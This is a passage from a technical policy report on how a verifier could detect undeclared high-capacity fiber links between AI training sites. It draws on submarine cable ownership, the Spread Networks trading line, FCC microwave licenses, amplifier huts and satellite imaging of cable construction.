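The companies that run the largest AI sites are also the main users of undersea cables, so their presence on a cable is weak evidence that it connects AI sites. Content providers and large cloud companies accounted for 74% of worldwide use in 2024, according to *Global Submarine Cable Market Trends* (Mauldin, 2025). TeleGeography (2024) finds that they dominate the Atlantic more than any other route, and lists traffic between their own data centers as one reason they invest in cables.

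Measuring the internet from outside doesn't reliably show which submarine cables a link uses. *A Hop Away From Everywhere* (Carisimo, 2024) describes an attempt to match internet routes to cables with traceroute, a tool that lists the routers on a path and the delay to each. For jumps between routers that crossed an ocean, 64% of the ends were 500 km or more from the nearest landing point on the route, although they were expected to be near the coast. Chicago, more than 1,000 km inland, appeared to be one jump away from 60 countries. A single jump could also run over several cables in a row, as one from Seattle to Singapore did by way of Japan. These links carried public traffic, and a private link between two AI sites would probably not show up in such measurements at all.

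A verifier would do better to ask the owners, which is practical because there are few fiber pairs. If none of the 12 Atlantic cables had more than 16 pairs, the number Thompson gives for a new cable from Brazil to New Jersey, there would be at most 192 pairs in total. A single 864-strand cable on land has 432. The verifier could ask who holds each pair and where its terminal equipment is installed, then compare the answers from the two landing countries.

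Such a list would probably expose an undeclared link that used whole fiber pairs leased from an independent owner. It would be less reliable for a link that used a few channels on a shared pair, because the customer may have bought them from a reseller. It would be least reliable for a cable like Fastnet, which Thompson describes as AWS's first private cable. The industry knew about Fastnet long before it was laid, but there may be no outside owner or co-owner to contradict AWS's account of how it uses the pairs.

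## Two cases from high-frequency trading: a secret fiber line and licensed radio networks

In 2009 and 2010, Spread Networks dug a fiber route from Chicago to New Jersey that few outsiders heard about until it was nearly ready. Other companies then connected the same two places by radio, and researchers mapped their networks in detail from public records. Because the endpoints were the same, the two cases provide a rough natural experiment on whether outsiders can find a link that its owner would rather keep secret.

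The fiber line and the radio networks both served high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell automatically and a fraction of a millisecond can be worth a lot of money. Futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date) trade in the Chicago area, and most American shares trade in data centers in New Jersey. Futures prices tend to move first, so a trader who gets news of a price change to New Jersey before anyone else can profit from it.

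### Spread's 825-mile trench

Before Spread, the fastest round trip traders had found took 14.65 milliseconds, according to *Flash Boys*, Michael Lewis's 2014 book about high-frequency trading. Most cables followed railroads, which wind through the mountains of Pennsylvania. Spread dug a straighter route and cut the round trip to about 13.3 milliseconds.

The plastic tube that Lewis describes was 1.5 inches wide but had room for 400 strands, or 200 pairs. With the equipment Meta uses today, 200 pairs could carry about 10 Pbps, more than the 6 Pbps that each link needs in Epoch AI's 23-site example. The route that Spread kept secret therefore had room for enough fiber to serve even a very large training run.

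Hardy (2010), in *Spread Networks to debut low latency New York to Chicago dark fiber*, reports that the project took "several years" and that Spread planned to unveil it on June 22, 2010. Digging probably took about the last year of that. In the summer of 2009, 205 crews of eight were at work, but construction in one Pennsylvania township was not due to start until January 2010.

Many more people knew about the digging than about its purpose. About 2,000 people worked on the line, including advisers and inspectors. The crews worked in small groups and knew only the local part of the cable's route. They were told to answer questions with "Just laying fiber" and to report anyone who asked too many. The makers of optical equipment had to know more. Four of them were ready to supply Spread's customers at the launch, and one, ADVA, told Hardy that Spread's requirements had influenced the design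 of its product.

Regulators and local officials also had to know something about the project, and some of what they knew was public. In April 2009, 14 months before the launch, New Jersey's utility regulator authorized Northeastern ITS to offer telecom services. The New Jersey Board of Public Utilities' *In the Matter of the Petition of Northeastern ITS, LLC* (2009) names Spread Networks as the company's parent and mentions a planned east–west fiber route that private companies could use to connect "highly valued data-centric facilities" in the state. This strongly hinted at the line's purpose, but the authorization covered all of New Jersey and didn't specify the route.

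Around the end of 2009, the Pennsylvania news site GantNews reported that Northeastern ITS was about to build a fiber line through Lawrence Township. The project would create 420 jobs in Pennsylvania and employ more than 20 firms from the state. Pennsylvania's transportation department had approved the plans, and the contractor, InfraSource, would leave notices on residents' doors, listing a hotline number for questions.

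In early 2010, officials in another township discussed InfraSource's plans for a cable "from Cleveland to New Jersey". TNOnline's *Fiber optic cables set to be installed through West Penn* lists the roads the cable would follow and the depth of its three conduits. The article mentions neither Spread nor Northeastern ITS, but the contractor, the engineers and the timing match, so the cable was probably the same line.

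Anyone who put these three documents together would have known the parent company, the contractor, much of the route and something about the intended customers. The main gap was the Chicago end. There is no sign that anyone did this, and the local reports gave readers little reason to try, because both presented the line as a way to bring better internet service to the area.

In the book's epilogue, "Riding the Wall Street Trail," Lewis meets cyclists who had seen crews digging beside a Pennsylvania road in 2010. A local official had told them it was a government project to bring faster internet to colleges. The line was private, but the official's account wasn't completely wrong about the customers. In 2012, Northeastern ITS, which was preparing to bring high-speed service to Franklin, Pennsylvania, listed schools and universities among the kinds of customers it served.

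### What a verifier might have found

Spread kept its line secret from competitors, who had little reason to follow township meetings in Pennsylvania. But a verifier would probably have found a trench of this length, because it would have known which data centers to watch and could have searched for permits along the corridor between them. If it had found only one stretch, it could have followed the rest on the ground. Lewis describes white marker poles with orange domes every few hundred yards, which a determined hiker could follow from one exchange to the other.

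Recognizing the line's purpose would have been harder. It looked to local officials like any other carrier's route, and some customers used it as one. If a developer leased a few strands in such a cable to connect two AI sites, the carrier's public description of the project could still be accurate.

A whistleblower reward program might not have helped much either, because most of the two thousand workers didn't know where the cable ended or what it was for.

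This one case can't give a detection probability. It is also a biased example, since the public knows about the line largely because Spread needed customers and eventually announced itself. Equinix's *Spread Networks Introduces the Lowest Latency Fiber Network* (2011) shows that by January 2011 the company was selling connections to another New Jersey data center. A developer connecting its own sites would never need a public launch. On the other hand, the officials who handled Spread's permits had no duty to find out who would use the line, and an agreement could require officials to do so.

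Local records can be more informative when the builder isn't hiding anything. In March 2026, The Daily Standard (2026) reported that Zayo, which agreed to buy Spread in 2017, had received road permits in Mercer County, Ohio, for a route from Chicago to Columbus.

### Reconstructing radio networks from licenses

Light travels through glass at about two-thirds of its speed through air, so traders began using microwave radio around 2011. Microwave networks send signals along a chain of towers, each in sight of the next.

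*A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks* (Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed these networks from the FCC's license database. Each license gives the locations of a transmitter and its receivers, the frequencies they use, and the license's start and end dates.

They began with all licenses within 10 km of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's data center in Aurora, Illinois, and kept the types that a private microwave network would need. This left 57 companies. The New Jersey data centers are more than 1,100 km away, so a network with ten or fewer licenses would need gaps of over 100 km between towers, too far for the links to work well. Removing companies with fewer than 11 licenses left 29.

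They then collected all of each company's licenses and joined the links that met at the same tower. For the last stretch, they assumed that fiber ran straight from the data center to a tower up to 50 km away. If a company's network had several possible paths, they calculated the fastest. On April 1, 2020, nine companies had an unbroken path from Aurora to a data center in Secaucus, New Jersey. The fastest took 3.962 milliseconds one way, and the next took 0.4 microseconds longer.

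The same records show how the networks changed. New Line Networks, the fastest in 2020, received 55 licenses in 2015 and had a complete path by the start of 2016. National Tower Company canceled 71 licenses in 2017 and 2018, and its network ceased to exist.

It was harder to tell who owned each network, because some firms filed under other names for competitive reasons. Little information was available online about Jefferson Microwave, for example, but Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2014), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, traced it to a company called McKay Brothers. Bhattacherjee and colleagues found clues about some other owners in license files and news stories, but they couldn't confirm every owner, so they used the names on the licenses.

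Filing under several names can also hide a network from this method. If two companies each license half of a route, the method treats them as separate networks, and neither has a complete path. Laughlin and colleagues found one route with licenses in three companies' names. A company that licenses only a small part of a route could also fall below the 11-license cutoff.

The true number of networks in 2020 may therefore have been higher than nine. It may also have been lower, because Bhattacherjee and colleagues assumed that every active license on a complete path meant a working link. They had no list from the operators to check against, and they couldn't see links on unlicensed frequencies, although they considered these unlikely on such a crowded corridor.

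Single towers can be just as easy to trace. Lewis noticed an FCC number on the fence around a tower in Pennsylvania. About a week after the book came out, the brokerage Themis Trading used the number to find the tower's township and coordinates, which it published on its blog.

This kind of search depends on what regulators disclose. In *HFT in my backyard*, Laumonier traced trading networks in Belgium but found the radio regulators there much less open, and had to combine scattered official files with visits to towers. Photographs of one tower showed that a trading firm had added a third dish over the summer of 2014.

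### Why fiber is harder to trace

Radio signals can interfere with one another, so radio networks need licenses, and the FCC has to know where each transmitter is and where it points. Light in a fiber doesn't disturb anyone else's signal, so regulators have had no similar reason to list the equipment at the ends of every fiber. Northeastern ITS needed only one authorization to offer service anywhere in New Jersey, while a microwave company needs a license for each transmitter.

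A verifier would like to search for every link that starts within 10 km of an AI site, but no fiber database allows this. An agreement could create one, though it would still lack a safeguard that radio licensing has. An unlicensed transmitter on a busy corridor is likely to interfere with a licensed one, whose owner will complain. An undeclared fiber pair doesn't interfere with other links, so it wouldn't prompt such a complaint.

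A developer couldn't avoid a search for fiber by using long-distance microwave, because microwave networks carry far too little data. Laughlin and colleagues put Jefferson Microwave's licensed capacity in 2012 at 330 Mbps in each direction. The 15 Chicago–New Jersey routes they identified had a combined capacity of about 3.4 Gbps. Traders can use these networks because they need only small amounts of data. Even so, MacKenzie (2014) reports in *Be grateful for drizzle* that they usually have to cut down the stream of market data to fit.

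The table shows how long each connection would take to send one 16-terabit update, the size used earlier for a one-trillion-parameter model. It leaves out the light delay.

| Connection | Capacity each way | Time to send the update |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson Microwave in 2012 | 330 Mbps | 13.5 hours |
| All 15 microwave routes in 2012 | 3.4 Gbps | 78 minutes |
| A link at the proposed threshold | 1 Tbps | 16 seconds |
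| One fully equipped fiber pair | 51.2 Tbps | 0.3 seconds |

Newer radios may be faster, but a network would need about 300 times the combined capacity of all 15 routes to reach the threshold. Even exchanging updates only once every 100 steps would take 32 Gbps for this model, more than nine times that combined capacity. A verifier looking for high-capacity links can therefore leave long microwave routes out of its search.

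### Signs of a new link in market data

A license doesn't prove that a link is working, so Laughlin and colleagues also looked for the link's effects on trading. They used records from 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012 to measure, millisecond by millisecond, how orders and trades in New Jersey responded each time the price of a popular Chicago futures contract changed. The investments traded in New Jersey included a fund that follows the same share index as the futures contract. A typical day had about 10,000 price rises and probably about as many falls, so they could average out much of the unrelated trading.

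Over the period, the delay before the earliest responses in New Jersey fell by about 3 milliseconds, from an initial 7 or 8. It fell by about 1 to 1.5 milliseconds around August 2010, when Spread's line came into use. From about March 2011, it fell by roughly another 2 milliseconds, which Laughlin and colleagues attribute partly to the new microwave networks.

Faster links can't explain all of the change. By 2012, some New Jersey trading was responding in less than 3.93 milliseconds, the time light needs to travel the distance. Laughlin and colleagues suggest that algorithms were predicting price changes, or that firms were timing orders in both places in advance. The Chicago exchange also moved its computers during the period, which makes the effect of any one link harder to measure.

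Laughlin and colleagues already knew about Spread's line when they interpreted the data. They could have told from the market data alone that information was traveling faster, but not who owned the new link or where it ran. The method is therefore more useful for confirming that a suspected link is working than for discovering an unknown one.

AI training doesn't produce a public, precisely timed record like this, and training would barely benefit from data arriving a millisecond or two sooner. Electricity use might offer a similar sign, though this appears to be untested. If two sites briefly stop calculating in every 5-second step to exchange updates, their power use could dip at the same time. A verifier with precisely timed power readings from both sites could check whether the dips coincided more often than chance would explain. Ordinary electricity meters usually record totals over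 many minutes, so they wouldn't show such brief dips.

The dips might not be visible even with better meters, because batteries could smooth them out and sites that keep calculating during the exchange would have no reason to pause. Matching dips would be evidence of joint training, but they wouldn't prove that the sites had a high-capacity link, because sites that exchange updates rarely over an ordinary connection could also pause together.

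A finished model could provide a cruder clue if it seemed to have needed more computing than any one of the developer's declared sites could have supplied in the time available. The verifier would then have a good reason to ask where it was trained. But outsiders' estimates of training compute can be far off, and even with a correct estimate, the verifier wouldn't know which sites had worked together.

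## Amplifier huts along long routes

Once grass has grown over the cable trench, amplifier huts are the main thing a verifier can look for between two distant AI sites. Physics largely determines how many huts a route needs, but it is much harder to tell from outside what a hut contains or whose fiber it serves.

### Why the light needs boosting

Glass scatters and absorbs a little of the light passing through it. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB). A 10 dB loss leaves a tenth of the light, and a 20 dB loss leaves a hundredth. Ordinary fiber loses about 0.2 dB per kilometer, so an 80 km stretch loses 16 dB and leaves one-fortieth of the light. Over 1,100 km, the loss would be 220 dB, and a channel that started with 1 milliwatt would deliver about one photon to the far end every two weeks.

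Better glass would do little to reduce the need for amplifiers. *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (Saber and Jiang, 2026) puts the lowest loss on record at about 0.14 dB per kilometer, which is only 30% better than four decades ago and close to the physical limit. Brighter lasers don't remove the need either, because intense light in glass distorts the signal. The best power for a narrow channel is typically 1 to 1.6 milliwatts.

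These limits set the power budget of a span, the stretch between two amplifiers. A channel that starts at 1 milliwatt drops to 0.025 milliwatts after 80 km, so the amplifier has to multiply it by 40, which adds noise roughly in proportion to the boost. If the builder doubled the spacing to 160 km, only 1/1,600 of the light would arrive, and each amplifier would add about 40 times as much noise. Even with half as many amplifiers, the total noise would be about 20 times higher. Builders therefore can't skip many huts to make a route less conspicuous.

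An amplifier boosts every channel on a strand at once, including the noise, without reading the data. When there is too much noise, the operator has to regenerate the signal by turning each channel back into electrical data and sending it on with a new laser. The 65 Tbps link in the earlier two-site example has about 82 channels, so a regeneration site would need about 164 transceivers, two for each channel, which an inspector could count.

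A 1,100 km link can usually do without regeneration. Spread Networks (2012) was already sending 100 Gbps channels from Chicago to New York without it. In a trial on a working network, GÉANT (2025), which connects Europe's research networks, sent a 400 Gbps channel over a 3,403 km land route. Faster channels don't reach as far, but a verifier should still expect most huts to contain only amplifiers.

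### How many huts a route needs

If both ends of the link are inside AI sites, the number of huts is:

huts = (route length ÷ spacing, rounded up) − 1

At 80 km spacing, a 1,100 km route has 14 spans and 13 huts. Spacing on real routes varies somewhat. The St. Louis–Tulsa line has eight huts over 500 miles. Aureon's *460 Miles. 2,000 Hours and Counting* describes nine amplifier sites between Iowa Falls and Chicago. Zayo's *Spread Ultra Low Latency Route* lists 13 sites along the 827-mile Spread line, including one at each end.

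| Route | Length | Sites between the ends | Average span | Huts on an 1,100 km route at the same spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa Falls–Chicago | 740 km | 9 | 74 km | 14 |
| St. Louis–Tulsa | 805 km | 8 | 89 km | 12 |
| Chicago–New Jersey (Spread) | 1,331 km | 11 | 111 km | 9 |

A verifier who finds one hut therefore knows roughly how far along the route to look for the next. Hut counts are less reliable on old routes. According to Meta, early huts stood only 30 to 40 km apart, so some routes may have more huts than today's equipment needs.

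### What a hut looks like

The amplifier huts planned for Stone Mountain, Georgia, near Atlanta, are a good example of new ones. AECOM's *Special Land Use Permit (SLUP) Application* (2026), which the engineering firm wrote for Middle Mile Infrastructure, proposes two prefabricated concrete buildings on a vacant lot beside a strip mall, with room for two more. Each measures 24 by 36 feet, stands 12.5 feet high and has six air conditioners that run day and night. The plans also include natural gas generators for power cuts, an 8-foot wall to block the noise and a 20-foot-wide drive. An overhead power line already reaches the lot. No staff will be based there, but someone will visit in a pickup truck about once a month.

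Zayo's site near Campo, California, is more rural. The County of San Diego's *Zoning Administrator Hearing Report* (2025) describes plans for an 846-square-foot building with a generator, a 12-foot wall and a razor-wire fence. The building would go behind older ones on a site the county first approved for fiber equipment in 1998. The county notified 22 people before the hearing. The site plan in the county's file shows where the new fiber lines enter, but a neighbor driving past might not notice any change.

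Permits for huts can be hard to find because counties use different names for them, so a verifier would have to search under several. DeKalb County, where Stone Mountain is, has no zoning category for huts, so AECOM applied under one for wireless equipment. San Diego's report uses both "fiber optic cable regeneration station" and "wireless telecommunications building".

Huts also vary widely in size. Hoch's *Spread Networks*, a page by the architects of several huts on that line, lists each at 1,960 square feet, including space for customers' equipment. In Fiber Broadband Association's *Fiber for Breakfast Week 7*, a manager at a company that builds huts says they range from 17 to 200 racks and are often on cables with 864 strands.

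Meta's 2025 redesign of its huts is meant to make them quicker to build. The new hut has room for 24 racks and uses panels that two people can carry. Crews would put up the building and install its equipment in three or four days, without a crane, which would give a verifier less time to notice the work. Meta is also considering replacing diesel generators with hydrogen fuel cells, so a checklist based on today's huts may not fit future ones.

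### Guessing the number of lit strands from outside

Floor space used to be a fair guide to how many fiber pairs a hut could serve. Lightwave's *Fiber's AI densification* reports that huts built before the AI boom were designed for around four pairs per rack. At that density, a 17-rack hut could serve 68 pairs, and the 120 pairs on each link in Epoch AI's 23-site example would need 30 racks.

New amplifiers have made floor space almost useless as a guide. Xenos (2026), in *Optimizing Optical Architectures for Cloud and AI Networks*, says equipment from Ciena can serve 128 pairs per rack, so all 120 pairs would fit in one rack. In one of her examples, a 20 Pbps network needs 22 huts with conventional equipment and one with the new kind. Nokia's *When AI meets line systems* describes a module 1.75 inches high that amplifies four pairs, so the two pairs in the 65 Tbps example would use half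 of it.

Power draw is hard to interpret too. Meta says that racks in huts used to draw 600 to 800 watts, or up to 200 watts per pair at four pairs per rack. North American huts typically use 2.5 to 3 times as much electricity as their equipment alone, mostly because of inefficient cooling. At 200 watts per pair, a hut with 16 pairs would draw 8 to 9.6 kilowatts in total.

If a hut instead uses newer amplifiers, which Ciena says can cut power by up to 75%, and meets Meta's goal of keeping total power use below 1.5 times that of the equipment alone, the result is very different. At 50 watts per pair, 120 pairs would draw about 9 kilowatts, including cooling. The same electricity bill could therefore come from a hut with 16 pairs or one with 120.

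A small link would not be noticeable in a hut's total power draw. Even with older amplifiers, two fiber pairs would add only 1 to 1.2 kilowatts, including cooling. A 24-rack hut at 2 kilowatts per rack draws 120 to 144 kilowatts with ordinary cooling, so the link would add about 1%, and a warm afternoon could easily change the draw by more than that. A jump of tens of kilowatts would be worth asking about, though it might come from another customer's equipment.

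Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so a thermal camera has the same problem, and sunlight also interferes. At midday, the roof of one of the Georgia buildings could receive about 80 kilowatts of sunlight, far more than the heat from two pairs. Night images would avoid the sun but still couldn't separate one customer's amplifiers from another's.

The number of air conditioners can hint at how much equipment the owner has planned for. The Georgia buildings have six each, while the California one has two for almost the same floor area. The Georgia owner may expect more equipment, but some of the units could be spares.

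None of these measures shows how many channels on a fiber pair carry data. Operators often fill unused channels with dummy light to keep the amplifiers steady, so a pair with one working channel can draw about as much power as a full pair.

### Links with few huts or none

Two AI sites less than about 100 km apart don't need an amplifier hut between them, because equipment inside the sites can cover the distance. Many linked sites are this close. Patel and colleagues describe three Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska about 15 miles (24 km) from one another and a fourth about 50 miles (80 km) away. The most distant campus in Meta's Prometheus cluster is also close enough to the others to connect without a hut.

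Developers have ordinary business reasons to stretch this distance. Gage reports in *Developing the first tailored optical solutions for scale across AI applications* that Ciena's customers want regional links that avoid amplifier sites "at all costs", since huts need land, buildings and power. One solution is Raman amplification, which sends extra light into the fiber from the ends so that the glass itself boosts the signal.

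The longest high-capacity links without a hut are more than twice the usual span. *99.35 Tb/s Ultra-wideband Unrepeated Transmission* (2022) reports an experiment that sent 99.35 Tbps over 257.5 km of unusually low-loss glass fiber. That capacity is well above the 65 Tbps in the two-site example. The same equipment would not reach as far over ordinary cable.

Hollow-core fiber, which guides light through air instead of glass, can go further still. *Energy-Efficient Hollow-Core Fibre Transmission* (2026) cites an experiment that reached 301.7 km. Tom's Hardware's *China's hollow-core fiber trial pushes 51.3 Tb/s over 128 miles* reports that a Chinese field trial carried 51.3 Tbps over 206.5 km, and notes that links of over 300 km have had far lower capacity. So for sites up to about 260 km apart, a verifier can't treat the absence of huts as evidence that there is no high-capacity link.

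Hollow-core fiber could also reduce the number of huts on long routes. Boddeda, Castineiras Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsely repeated 21.7 Tb/s Net-Rate Transoceanic Transmission*, sent data over 6,660 km with an amplifier every 266 km. They put about 2.5 watts of light into each span, counting all the channels. Each span lost 27 dB, a factor of 500, so about 5 milliwatts reached the other end. Ordinary glass fiber would lose 53 dB over 266 km, a factor of 200,000, and couldn't have carried so much light without distortion.

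At that spacing, an 1,100 km route would need only four huts. The experiment sent light 25 times around one span of fiber in a laboratory, so conditions on a real route could be harder. The developer would also have to install new cable, because old cables contain ordinary glass. Saber and Jiang mention reports that large cloud companies have already deployed thousands of kilometers of hollow-core fiber.

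### Shared huts and existing buildings

A developer that leases strands on an existing route would normally put its amplifiers in the huts already there. The Georgia site, for example, is meant for both private and public network providers. Fierce Network's *Ciena makes the case for hyper-rail photonics in data center fiber networks* reports that Ciena is making versions of its dense amplifiers for older huts as well as new ones.

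Some amplifiers have no hut of their own. Those at the Chicago end of the Spread line are in Suite 840 of a large building. Zayo lists 13 sites on the line, three more than the ten projects Hoch lists. The three are the Chicago suite and two sites in Ohio, and the two Ohio sites may also have used existing buildings. Amplifier huts can look much like other small utility buildings, and Data Center Frontier's *ILA Facilities* compares them to miniature utility substations.

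Owners can easily supply the locations, though. Zayo prints all 13 street addresses in a sales brochure. A verifier could use routes like this to test how many huts its analysts find without help, and how many ordinary utility buildings they mistake for huts.

New huts will soon be too common to be suspicious on their own. Fierce Network cites an estimate that operators need to build 92,000 route miles in five years to keep up with demand from data centers. At one hut every 50 to 60 miles, that would mean roughly 1,500 to 1,800 new huts, although some new cables will use existing sites. A more useful lead would be evenly spaced new huts between two AI sites, along a route that no carrier has announced.

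### What a visit inside can establish

Inside a hut, an inspector could count the amplifiers and follow the short fibers from each one to the panel where the cable enters. Every lit fiber pair on a long glass route needs amplification about every 100 km, so one visit could account for all the customers whose amplifiers are in that hut, without visiting each one.

The equipment can also take measurements. Nokia's modules include channel monitors, which show the wavelengths in use, and reflectometers, which send a pulse down a strand and time the echoes to locate joints and breaks. With the operator's help, an inspector could learn how many pairs are lit, roughly how many channels each carries and how long the next stretch of fiber is. Dummy light could make a channel look busier than it is, but this wouldn't affect a threshold based on what a pair could carry when fully equipped.

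The inspector could not see where the link ends. The strands lead to the next hut, perhaps 80 km away, and the name on the label may belong to a reseller. To trace a fiber pair to an AI site, the verifier would need either the carrier's strand assignments or visits to every hut along the way, and then an inspection at the site.

To tell declared links from the rest, an inspector could have the developer switch off the declared ones for a few seconds and watch which amplifiers lose their incoming light. The carrier would then have to explain who was using the fiber pairs that stayed lit, which would reveal something about its other customers. The test would also need scheduling, because the interruption could disrupt a training run.

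Visiting one hut is also not always enough, because several carriers may run cables between the same two cities, each with its own huts. The verifier would need to visit at least one hut on every cable. At a site like the one near Campo, where several buildings share a lot, an inspector admitted to only one building could miss a link that runs through another.

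## Satellite and aerial images of cable laying

Amplifier huts are visible for as long as a route is in use, but most of the cable between them is visible only while crews are laying it. Satellites can photograph that work without the host country's consent, an advantage that *How to Catch a GPU* also notes for finding data centers. However, cable trenches are narrow, crews fill them quickly, and they look much like trenches dug for other purposes.

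### What crews leave behind

Zayo's new line from Umatilla, Oregon, to Reno, Nevada, is 1,001 km long and has 13 amplifier sites, according to Converge Digest's *Zayo Completes 622-Mile AI-Ready Umatilla–Prineville–Reno Route* (2025). The Bureau of Land Management's *Zayo Prineville–Reno Fiber-Optic Project Environmental Assessment* (2022) explains how crews would lay the 150 km that cross the bureau's land.

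Where the soil allowed, crews would use a vibratory plow, which splits the ground and feeds conduit into the slit in a single pass. The bureau expected the soil to fall back and leave "essentially no exposed dirt". The California Public Utilities Commission's *Fiber Optic Cable Construction Methods* describes a messier result on another project, where the plow left a ridge about 12 inches high and an open slot 6 inches wide, which crews had to clear up within two days. Both documents describe how crews should work, so the actual traces could be messier.

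Crews would dig an open trench, 12 inches wide and 36 inches deep, where the ground was unsuitable for plowing or contained cultural sites. The bureau expected much of the route to need trenching. Crews typically keep no more than 1,000 feet of trench open at once and fill it by the end of the day.

Crews get under a stream or a paved road by drilling sideways from one small pit to another. The pits on Zayo's route measure about 4 feet by 1 foot, but the drilling rig and its support vehicles can take up 100 by 50 feet. In towns, crews may instead cut a narrow slot in the asphalt, a method called microtrenching. The Fiber Broadband Association (2023) says a crew of about ten averages 1,500 feet a day and usually cuts, fills and seals the slot on the same day.

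| Method | Opening in the ground | Daily progress per crew | Likely trace a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open trench | About 12 inches wide | Up to 1 km | A strip of bare or reseeded soil |
| Vibratory plow | 4 to 12 inches wide | 1 to 3 km | Vehicle tracks and perhaps a faint line |
| Directional boring | A small pit at each end | 100 to 300 m | Two small patches of soil |
| Microtrenching | 3 to 6 inches wide, in asphalt | About 460 m | A thin line of sealant |
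| Cable pulled through old conduit | None | Several km | None |
| Cable hung on existing poles | None | 1 to 3 km | None on the ground |

The daily rates, except the one for microtrenching, are rough and depend heavily on the terrain. Reseeded grass may take a growing season to hide a scar, and vehicle tracks in dry country can last for years.

Signs of cable laying are hard to spot beside a road. Zayo's crews would mostly dig 5 to 8 feet from the edge of an existing road, in a strip that road maintenance also disturbs. The bureau classified about 90% of the affected land as already developed.

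Vault lids and signs stay visible after the scar from laying the cable has disappeared. Zayo planned an access vault every 2,500 to 3,500 feet, with a lid of about 3 by 4 feet, and a sign roughly every 500 feet. At that spacing, the whole route would have about 1,100 vaults and 6,600 signs.

### What the sensors can resolve

The sharpest images that satellite companies commonly sell have pixels about 30 cm across, almost exactly the width of Zayo's trench. The table compares these images with two coarser kinds, using assumed image widths of 13 km at the finest resolution, 25 km at the middle one and 100 km at the coarsest.

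| Pixel size | Share of a pixel's width that a 30 cm trench fills | Width of a 20-foot work corridor | Usual time between images | Images to cover 1,000 km once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 100% | 20 pixels | Days, but only where a customer orders them | 77 |
| 3 m | 10% | 2 pixels | About a day | 40 |
| 10 m | 3% | Less than 1 pixel | About 5 days | 10 |

In a 30 cm image, an open trench appears as a line about one pixel wide, unless trees hide it. A 3 m image can't show the trench itself but may show the work corridor if machines have stripped the grass. Software can detect a faint change more easily when it continues in a line for hundreds of pixels. But if two images of a road are slightly misaligned, the road's edge seems to move, which produces a similar line.

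Finding short-lived digging takes images that are both sharp and frequent, and no single satellite mission supplies both, according to the summary of a pipeline-monitoring study in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. A verifier looking for cable laying would probably use frequent, coarse images to find places where the ground had changed, then order sharp images of those places.

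It may be easier to look for the digging machines. An excavator is several meters long, so it covers many pixels in a 30 cm image. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) reports that software at first classified excavators with 89% accuracy, and that 81% of its detections were correct. Many of the mistakes involved graders, which level soil. After the researchers trained the software to recognize graders too, the figures rose to 95% and 91%. An excavator is evidence that someone is digging, but not that they are laying cable.

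Radar satellites work through cloud and, because they provide their own illumination, at night. The echo from soil depends on how its clods and stones lie, so a change in the echo between passes suggests that something has moved them. Capella Space's *Monitoring Changes at a Mine Site Using Capella Data and ENVI® SARscape* uses this method to reveal recent excavation. A cable trench is far smaller than a mine, though, and rain, growing plants and farm plowing also change the echo. Even at the mine, Capella attributes some streaks in the image to the viewing angle and the shape of the pits.

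Aircraft and drones can show details a few centimeters across and can look from the side, so they could find vault lids and signs long after grass had covered the trench. Flying the length of Zayo's route would take only five hours at 200 km/h, a normal speed for helicopters that patrol pipelines. But *How to Catch a GPU* points out that a state can refuse access to its airspace. An AI agreement could include a right to fly, as the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 did. The treaty limited photographs to a resolution of 30 cm, about what commercial satellites offer today, and both the United States and Russia have since left it.

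### Searching a 1,000 km corridor every week

The Bureau of Land Management expected construction to take about ten months. Covering a 1,000 km corridor with 30 cm images every week for that long would take about 3,300 images. If clouds spoiled half the images taken, the satellites would have to take about 6,600.

The 77 images in each weekly set cover about 13,000 square kilometers. At an illustrative $20 per square kilometer, they would cost $260,000 a week, or about $11 million for the ten months. A government could afford that for a few suspicious pairs of sites. But 50 AI sites make 1,225 possible pairs, and the verifier wouldn't know which year to look in. Many pairs would share corridors, which would reduce the cost.

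Weekly images would also miss most of the fresh digging. If crews restore the surface after two days, each stretch has a two in seven chance of appearing in a weekly image before it is restored, or one in seven if half the images are cloudy. Even at one in seven, the images would show about 140 km of fresh digging over the course of a 1,000 km project. The verifier could look for crews that appeared a little farther along the same road each week, much as it could follow a series of requests to mark buried utilities.

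All this assumes that the verifier knows the corridor. If it knows only that the two sites are 1,000 km apart, where they are, and that the cable is at most 20% longer than a straight line, the possible routes fill an ellipse of about 625,000 square kilometers. Covering that area would take about 3,700 sharp images a week. But builders usually follow roads, railroads, pipelines or power lines. If five such corridors join the sites, each 1,100 km long, about 420 images a week would cover them. This smaller search would miss a cable laid across open farmland.

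Permits can narrow the search to a few kilometers. The bureau's assessment lists every square-mile section of its land that Zayo's line would cross, so a verifier could order images of those sections alone. It is harder to tell from such a document when construction will happen. The assessment dates from March 2022, and Zayo didn't finish the full route until November 2025. A notice that crews are about to dig would be a better signal of when to order sharp images.

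If the verifier learns of a route too late, it can still search archived images. Satellites with 3 m and 10 m pixels routinely photograph most land, even without a request, so old images may show roughly when crews worked there. Sharp images are less likely to exist for a remote roadside that interested no customer.

### Detection rates from pipeline monitoring

No published study appears to have measured how often satellites or aircraft find crews laying telecom cable. The closest evidence is from gas pipelines, whose operators look for anyone digging near their pipes.

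*Pipeline Integrity Management from Space* (Ridder, 2016) describes an eight-month trial in the western Netherlands. The trial used six radar images, taken 22 to 66 days apart, and reports from a helicopter that flew over the pipes every three weeks. Together, the two methods found activity at 152 places along about 90 km of route. The satellite found 134 of them (88%) and the helicopter 80 (53%).

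Those percentages overstate both methods' detection rates, because the total leaves out any place that both missed. The satellite found 62 of the 80 places that the helicopter found, or 78%, which is a more informative measure. Ridder, who runs Orbital Eye, the company that developed the satellite service, gives no false alarm rate for it.

The satellite missed 14 places that only the helicopter reported. Ten of these were probably short jobs that started and finished between two images. Laying cable past any one point is also a short job, so a satellite could miss it in the same way. The helicopter's observer didn't report 33 places where the pipeline company itself was working, despite instructions to report everything. Without those 33, the helicopter's share rises to 67% and the satellite's falls to 85%.

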